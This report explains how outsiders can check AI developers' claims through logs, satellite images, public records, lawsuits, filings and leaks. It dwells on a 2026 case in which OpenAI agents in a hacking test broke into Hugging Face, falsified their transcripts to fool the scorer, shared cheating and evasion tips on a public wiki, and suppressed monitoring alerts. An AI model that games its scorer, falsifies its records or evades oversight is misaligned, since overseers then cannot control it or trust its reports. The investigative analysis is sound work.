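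Similar failures can have different causes. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot, xAI said employees would no longer be able to change them without review. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed one of its own updates. The July failure shows that the new checks did not prevent harmful changes, but it does not show that another employee had bypassed them. The lack of a later database entry is also only weak evidence that a repair worked, since the failure may have recurred without being reported.

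Incident counts are a poor way to compare the safety of two companies. In an invented example, one company has 40 incidents and 800 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 50 million users. The second company has fewer incidents but four times as many per user. Even the rate per user could mislead, because journalists watch famous companies more closely and one company's users may give its agents riskier work. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count may simply reflect a broad range of products, and that editors can change a company's total by merging duplicate names. An evaluator who wants to know which of two chatbots handles dangerous requests better should give both the same requests, perhaps starting with the failures described in the database.

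## What can other companies and outside observers record for themselves?

When an AI agent uses another company's service, that company's servers usually log when each request arrived, which account and network address sent it, and what it asked for. Companies keep these logs to fix faults and catch intruders, and an AI developer has no right to edit them. In July 2026, the public first learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from such logs. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

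### Six weeks of disclosures

The first account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. From more than 17,000 logged events, the company could reconstruct what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. It could tell that AI agents were involved, but not whose they were. It wrongly suggested that they used either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any.

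On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability that it ran with some safeguards switched off. Three days later Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, called on the company to share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI contributed to it, so the timeline is not fully independent of the developer. But Hugging Face had already counted over 17,000 events in its first disclosure, before it knew OpenAI was involved, so the evidence for the attack's scale does not depend on OpenAI.

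On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during their visits to OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

### Who noticed first?

According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside the company's research systems, and staff had no reason at the time to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its systems were broken into. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account that the agents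 had used. OpenAI's earlier statement, in July, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" could easily be misread to mean that OpenAI found the break-in by itself.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes the same sequence of events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The two accounts differ only on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, which was 16 July according to the talk and 17 July according to the report. In both, OpenAI was writing as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had taken its data.

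Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before the alert at OpenAI. But OpenAI had already seen its agents misbehave. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same hacking test and advised that the run could continue. After another on 5 July, they took the affected server offline, and testing resumed two days later. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts these among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

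Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attacker by comparing records. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but didn't know who was behind it, while OpenAI had misbehaving agents and a set of stolen credentials whose use it had not yet traced.

### What each side could see

Hugging Face had a log of actions. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. They also had an archive of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems.

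| Question | Hugging Face's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 9 to 13 July, with 44 per cent of the actions on 11 July | The agents' messages peaked on 11 July, and they lost access on 13 July |
| Who was responsible? | Unknown until 20 July | Two OpenAI models, with an unreleased one doing most of the work |
| How many agents took part? | Unclear; the July summary refers to "the agent" | About 700 |
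| What did they reach? | Internal systems, and five customer datasets that seemed related to the hacking test | 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and four private code repositories |
| Why did they do it? | Apparently to steal the test's answers | Mainly to find out how the test was scored |

Both sets of records support the dates. Hugging Face's daily counts, as listed in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, rose from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents' messages peaked. Actions and messages are different things, so their totals can't be compared, but the timing agrees. Both sets of records also support the link to OpenAI, because the credentials, server name and storage account match. Only Hugging Face could say which of its customers' files the agents had opened, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the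 extent of the damage.

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face saw that the agents had opened datasets whose names suggested a connection with the test, and inferred that they wanted to copy the solutions. OpenAI said much the same in its July statement. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning and messages. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by the intended method. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. An agent with either motive would have opened many of the same files, so no one could have determined the motive from a log of its actions.

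A victim can also misread its own logs. Hugging Face first gave the impression that the agents had hacked Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that it then revised its timeline to make clear that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) lists further corrections to the length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the part played by third parties. None changes the main story, but an evaluator who saved only the first version would have repeated its mistakes.

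Victims that store other people's data also have an interest in making the damage look limited. By late July, Hugging Face was also working closely with OpenAI, which had given it special access to models for defending its systems. There is no sign that this affected what Hugging Face published, but an evaluator should ask for the underlying logs where possible.

### When the transcripts may be false

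About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to take one action but had taken another. They found 96 such transcripts and suspect a few more. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious attempts. The false entries were meant to deceive the automated scorer, and the agents never mentioned trying to deceive people in the reasoning that the investigators read. Either way, anyone who relies on the transcript gets the wrong information, and a more skilful falsification might have gone unnoticed.

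The message archive has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the archive in any important way, but can't rule it out.

They tested the completeness of their data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the traffic on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This test is a good way to detect missing transcripts, but it can't expose false entries in the transcripts they had.

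Investigators can check an agent's transcripts against Hugging Face's logs for any action that reached its servers. If the logs contain an action that appears in no transcript, a transcript is missing, incomplete or false. If a transcript contains a request to Hugging Face that never arrived, the request may have failed on the way or the agent may have invented it. An agent would have to alter both the logs and the transcripts so that they still matched to hide an action from an investigator who had both.

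This protection has limits. The agents had got deep into some of Hugging Face's systems, so its records were not entirely out of their reach. Hugging Face also took much of its July timeline from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they had taken over, which it compared with its own platform's logs. An action that Hugging Face's own servers recorded is therefore better supported than one that appears only in the outside machine's logs. Hugging Face's logs also could not cover what the agents did entirely inside OpenAI.

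Both investigations depended on AI to read the material. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, the released OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. When they asked for a second review, the reviewing model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work. GLM-5.2 surely makes mistakes too, but it is less likely to make the same ones, so a conclusion both investigations reached is a little more reliable than the number of human readers would suggest.

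### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on 29 July. They planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for any agent that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

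OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards its agents had been using since May, and the days up to 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the hacking test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The investigators did not look into whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. They also had to leave aside whether OpenAI responded well.

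OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

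Critics objected to most of these terms. Some argued that an investigation can't be independent when the company under investigation chooses the dates and edits the result. Others thought it reckless to rely on a model that had joined the attack, since the method would fail completely if models ever covered for one another. A few wanted the law to require an outside investigation after any serious incident, with the kind of access that air-crash investigators have.

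Wijk and colleagues acknowledge many of the same limits, and admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editing. But they argue that bringing in independent researchers early, while the company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth, and received more data when they asked for it. They hope other developers will follow OpenAI's example.

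Their case is stronger than the critics allow in one respect, because without the visits the public would have had only OpenAI's description of the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face's mistaken guess about the motive might have gone uncorrected. The critics are right about the restriction on dates, which seems more serious than the redactions. Readers of the report can see where a redaction removed an important detail, but they can't tell what the investigators would have found in May or in the week after 13 July.

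### Traces on other people's websites

Outsiders soon found some of what had happened in May. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for unauthorised agents when they discovered more than 15,000 edits that AI agents had made to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used the site to exchange tips on cheating in their tasks and avoiding detection. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

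A public wiki keeps every edit with its date, so the researchers could read what the agents had written without asking anyone. Working out who had run the agents was harder. About half of them used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, but anyone can pick such a name. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Each clue is weak alone, but together they made a fairly good case that OpenAI had run the agents. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks.

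Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI the findings before publication, so it could not redact them or correct any errors. The company said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. It later acknowledged the activity on the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

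Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, then gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He and other members of a volunteer Discord group called Swarmchasers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of only a few posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers can't connect most of the sites to any company. Their method is also more likely to find agents that behave like the ones they already know about. Now that the phrases are public, a prankster could copy them.

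Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Wiedermann-Möller next found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used someone's exposed credentials that day to look for a file, and it maintained that this covered the event. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than OpenAI's report described. Two outside experts, including Von Arx, who had worked on the wiki, agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. Nobody found evidence that the May attempt had succeeded or was connected to the July break-in.

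In another case, outsiders seem to have known before OpenAI did that its agents had carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after Von Arx's group had found it. Before then, an evaluator with full access to OpenAI's incident files would have found nothing about RubyGems.

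Volunteers found all these cases because the agents left public traces. They have nothing to search if an agent misbehaves inside its developer's systems, or on a private server whose owner never checks the logs. As with users' posts, we can't estimate how often agents misbehave from the count of 14 sites. Many companies also delete old logs to save space, so an evaluator who suspects an incident should immediately ask the affected company to preserve its records.

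### Data centres from above

Some claims concern buildings and machines, which outsiders can photograph. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large AI data centres. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool. Epoch AI's analysts identify the cooling units in an image, count and measure their fans, and estimate how much heat the units can remove. Permits may also give the planned floor area or the number of backup generators, and a series of images shows how quickly the site is growing.

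Suppose, using invented figures, that the cooling units can remove 160 megawatts of heat from the computers, and that each chip with its share of supporting equipment uses 1.6 kilowatts. The site could then hold about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has warned that true cooling capacity may be as much as double or half of such an estimate, because fans of the same size can run at different speeds. In this example, the site could therefore hold anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000 chips. It may contain fewer chips than it could hold, because some racks may be empty, and what gets built may differ from the plans in the permit.

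Heat can also show whether a machine is running. In early 2025, xAI was powering its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines, and had applied for a permit for 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, obtained aerial photographs that showed 35. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the rest. The group then published thermal images from a flight in April, showing at least 33 turbines giving off a lot of heat.

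A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which depends mainly on how hot a surface is. It can't measure how much power a turbine is producing or what it is emitting, and a turbine stays warm for a while after it shuts down. One flight also captures only one moment, which the group had chosen. Even so, the images showed at least 18 more hot turbines than the mayor had said were on. A small error in reading the images could not explain a gap that large, though the company might have started more turbines after the mayor last had information. Another flight on a different day could have tested that explanation without xAI's permission.

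This kind of evidence can contradict a company's claims about how much computing power it has or how it generates its electricity. It reveals very little about how a model behaves, because a building looks the same from the air whether its chips are running a safe model or a dangerous one. It can't even confirm that a company has stopped training. Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August 2026 to add safety measures, but satellite images might have shown no change, since the company could have used the same chips to answer customers' questions.

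## What do purchasing records, court files and company filings reveal?

When a public body buys an AI system, officials have to say what they want, choose a supplier and account for the money. They keep the resulting documents in government files, where the developer can't edit or delete them.

| Document | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tender (the invitation to bid) and bids | What the buyer asked for and what each supplier promised |
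| Contract | Permitted uses, and any duty to test the system or report faults |
| Impact assessment | Which harms officials expected and how they planned to prevent them |
| Test results | How often the system went wrong on the buyer's own cases |
| Usage logs | What officials typed and what the system answered |
| Invoices | Whether the buyer really used the system, and how much |

Some of these documents may not exist. A city that never asked its supplier for test results has none to release, and freedom of information laws usually don't cover the supplier's own files.

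### Asking for the file

Anyone can use a freedom-of-information law to ask a public body for its records. An American federal agency has 20 working days to decide, with up to ten more in unusual circumstances, but complicated requests often take months or years. British bodies also have 20 working days, and Dutch ones have four weeks, which they can extend by two. Requesters can appeal a refusal and then go to court. Specific requests help because officials can find the accuracy tests for a named system much more easily than "everything about AI".

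Every such law has exemptions, including for privacy and security. A Dutch ministry once refused to disclose a model used to detect welfare abuse, saying lawbreakers would then know which data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

In the United States, the main obstacle to getting government records about commercial AI is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that courts used to count information as confidential, in most cases, only if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in a case that began when the Argus Leader, a South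 Dakota newspaper, asked how much each shop earned from food stamps. The government can now withhold commercial information that a company treated as private and provided on the promise that it would stay private. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes the decision as overturning more than forty years of precedent.

An AI supplier that keeps its test results private therefore no longer has to show that a rival would profit from them. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) argues that the ruling has helped firms hide damaging information, but that two later appeals decisions could limit this effect. One applied a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. The other held that information isn't "commercial" merely because its release could have commercial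 consequences. An evaluator can use both arguments against a blanket refusal and ask for the rest of a document with the secrets blacked out.

### How reporters took apart Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture, which helped build the model, wrote that such technology would bring "unbiased citizen outcomes", and Richard Moti, a city alderman, said there was no bias in the model's input or output, according to the Pulitzer Center. Someone who had the model could test these claims.

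Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes how a group of investigative journalists sent requests across Europe for the documentation, evaluations, code and training data of similar models. Rotterdam first released the code that had trained its model, a list of the model's 315 input variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After about another year of negotiation, it handed over the trained model. None of the dozens of other bodies the journalists contacted handed over a trained model.

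Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found that the code behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the data. The journalists moved the records to a secure location, consulted lawyers and privacy experts, and decided to keep them until publication. Their best tests therefore depended on the city's mistake as well as on the law.

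The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each of which used the answers to up to nine questions about a person. Together the trees produced a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city referred the people with the highest scores for investigation. Lighthouse Reports counted people as high risk if they scored above the cut-off for the top tenth of the training data, and compared groups in two ways.

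The simpler comparison measured what share of each group in the real records scored above the cut-off. It couldn't show whether gender caused a difference, since women in the data might also have been younger or poorer than men. So the journalists made two copies of the records, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. Because the copies differed only in gender, gender must have caused any difference in the scores. The model flagged the female copies 1.25 times as often as the male copies.

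Parenthood shows why both comparisons are necessary. In the real records, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics parents tended to share. Poor Dutch had a much larger effect. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often with every language variable set to poor as with strong Dutch. It flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as an invented single Dutch man.

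The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some kind of breach in about 21 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 32 per cent of the people the model picked out would have broken a rule, and more than two-thirds would have broken none.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether the model wrongly accused women more often than men, because Rotterdam withheld the data showing which people had committed fraud. The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, and only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Some of the edited records may describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

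These limits matter less for Moti's claim than for a claim about accuracy. The model gave the same person a different score when only their gender changed, which is enough to contradict "no bias" in the ordinary sense. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led it to similar conclusions before it suspended the model in 2021. The code included a script to check for over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had not used. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public got the full picture only six years after the model went into use.

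### When the government rents a language model

Rotterdam could release a model because it had the file. A department that uses a commercial language model usually sends its questions to someone else's servers and doesn't have the model's weights, but it may still have the questions and answers. In March 2025, the magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked the chatbot which podcasts to appear on and why small firms were slow to adopt AI. Later that year, reporters in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from two city governments.

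Officials' chat logs show how they use a model at work, and the developer can't control which logs the public sees. But officials who know that anyone can request their chats may use a private account for awkward questions.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed more about how a developer supervises a model it has sold to a government. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the government wanted such limits removed, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon deemed the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

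Anthropic sued, and the government argued that the company might interfere with Claude during military operations. An Anthropic executive replied in a sworn statement that once Claude runs inside the government's closed systems, the company can't switch it off remotely or see what users type. This answered the government's concern well, but it also means that Anthropic can't monitor those systems for misuse as it monitors its ordinary service. An evaluator who tested only the public version couldn't find this out. The executive was a witness for one side, but would risk prosecution by lying under oath.

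### What governments publish without being asked

A requester has to know that a system exists before asking about it, and public registers can help. An executive order from 2020 requires most American civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which probably have some of the riskiest uses, don't have to publish inventories. In December 2023, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses.

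Since February 2024, Britain has asked central government departments to publish a record for each significant algorithmic tool, with its purpose, supplier, data and risks. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to a parliamentary committee. A missing entry in either country is therefore poor evidence that an agency doesn't use AI. An entry may give the system's name and supplier, which is enough to write a precise request.

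Purchasing rules can also require a supplier to give the government information. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, agencies that buy a language model should obtain its acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Under the executive order behind the guidance, agencies are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Large developers already publish most of these documents, so the rules add little for an evaluator unless an agency asks for more, such as the results of tests on the agency's own cases.

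### Documents that a court can force out

A lawsuit can uncover files that no freedom of information law covers. Before an American trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, even embarrassing ones. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in depositions, and a judge can punish a party that hides or destroys evidence.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Before the trial in spring 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions by most of the main people involved, according to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. The jury also saw emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*),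 but the verdict doesn't make the documents any less genuine.

A memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that independent board members had asked for screenshots to support the accusation. The testimony establishes who wrote the memo and for whom, which a leaked copy might not, but it doesn't establish that the accusation was true. This evidence bears on safety only indirectly. If a company says its board oversees safety decisions, an evaluator will want to know whether the directors trusted what management told them.

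Copyright cases have revealed more about training data, including details that tests of a finished model could not have established as clearly. In June 2025, a judge ruling in a case brought by authors described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, then bought and scanned millions of printed ones.

In chatbot-harm cases, the user's family often already has the chat history. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, included long extracts from his ChatGPT conversations in their lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. The family could copy the chats from his account, but only OpenAI has the records of what happened after each flag.

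Much of what discovery produces never becomes public, because a protective order usually restricts confidential documents to the lawyers, their experts and the court. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. Outside evaluators lack this kind of sample. By the rule of three, someone who searched all of it and found no failure of a given type could put the rate of that failure below about one in seven million. But the publishers' experts are looking for copied articles and can't use the conversations to study anything else.

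A sealed document may become public if a party relies on it in a motion or at trial, and outsiders can ask the judge to unseal it. But the case often settles before the document becomes public. Lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, so an evaluator should look for the rest of an email chain before relying on a single message.

### Eighty incidents or 27

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

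The higher figure is probably the most useful item in the complaint for an evaluator, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures to an investigator. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI concealed 53 serious incidents. The company may have used a broader definition when it answered the state than when it reported to the public, and the public has seen only the state's description of that answer. The figure also can't give a failure rate, because no one outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran.

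Other parts of the complaint are weaker evidence. The allegation that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth before safety is the plaintiff's argument, and nobody has yet tested it in court. The state also cites material that OpenAI itself published, such as its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint is not a second source for what that report says.

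In discovery, the state will presumably seek evidence of who at OpenAI let the hacking test continue despite the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and what they knew. It could also ask when OpenAI first realised that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That doesn't quite match the company's technical report, in which OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in their own systems and then contacted Hugging Face. Dated emails and alert records should resolve the discrepancy.

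The public may wait a long time for any of this. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and will keep working with the attorney general. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. California wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. A settlement on those terms could improve OpenAI's testing without adding any internal documents to the public court file.

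### What a developer tells investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company writes this document itself, but people who buy the shares can sue if it contains a false claim that matters to investors or is misleading because it omits a fact. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose.

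Liability for false statements in a company filing can be very large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Buyers can recover only losses caused by a false statement in the filing, up to the amount they paid. A false statement about catastrophic risk in a voluntary safety report can break California's SB 53, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The SEC does not vouch for a filing's accuracy, and the registration had not yet taken effect when Anthropic filed this amendment.

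Anthropic's filings include figures on how much of the company's programming AI has taken over. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Neither figure measures the speed of research or the share of it that Claude does alone. Anthropic's voluntary report in September said that Claude led 26 per cent of its model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026).

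The company's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects twice the normal pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what the company wrote about this in different documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
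|---|---|---|
| August | Voluntary risk report | Leading indicators suggest acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Original filing | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
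| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner notes that these statements are consistent, because the system card covers one model and the last amendment covers where the company expects its research to go. But Anthropic did not admit in the original filing that it had missed an earlier acceleration. It added that admission on 2 November and kept it on 10 November, when it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those pages would have missed it. The SEC keeps every version, so an evaluator can compare them line by line.

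The August risk report still contained information that the filings don't, such as a numerical estimate of the acceleration. METR, which read the unredacted version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. The filings disclose the decision but not the forecasts behind it, which future models are involved, or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Legal liability is also weaker for forecasts. Under American law, an honest prediction isn't false just because it turns out wrong, so investors would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe its forecast or left out facts that undermined it.

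Companies also write these documents to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's original filing considerably played down the danger of AI and made the company sound as normal as possible. Anthropic had a commercial reason to mention fast AI-driven research, which is a risk to the public but attractive to investors. The long lists of risks also protect companies from lawsuits, so a warning that something "may" happen is weak evidence that the company thinks it likely.

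Evaluators should also read the filings of a developer's suppliers and customers. Before Anthropic had published a filing of its own, SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power from xAI, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Companies that never offer shares to the public don't have to file a prospectus, but they may still appear in another company's prospectus.

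## What do leaks and inside sources add, and can an evaluator use them?

Lawyers and executives review a company's filings before outsiders see them. A leak shows outsiders what the company did not prepare for them, such as unpublished test results, warnings that managers overruled, or a written rule that staff ignore in practice. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and found weaknesses in an older version of the system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched the weaknesses that affected the version in use, and that METR had not checked this. An engineer on the monitoring team could probably say quickly whether the patches had been made, which no customer could determine.

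Insiders also get things wrong. Most of them see only part of a large company, and some have a grievance or a cause. Someone who leaks a warning may not have seen the reply, or may leave it out.

### What leaked, and what the companies admitted

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what staff should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

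In response to questions from Reuters before publication, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had since removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman called those examples wrong and contrary to the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not changed some other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the revised version.

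The document shows what Meta had told its staff to let the chatbots do, but not how often the chatbots did it. An evaluator could measure that from a test account, but without the leak couldn't have known whether the chatbots were breaking Meta's rules or following them.

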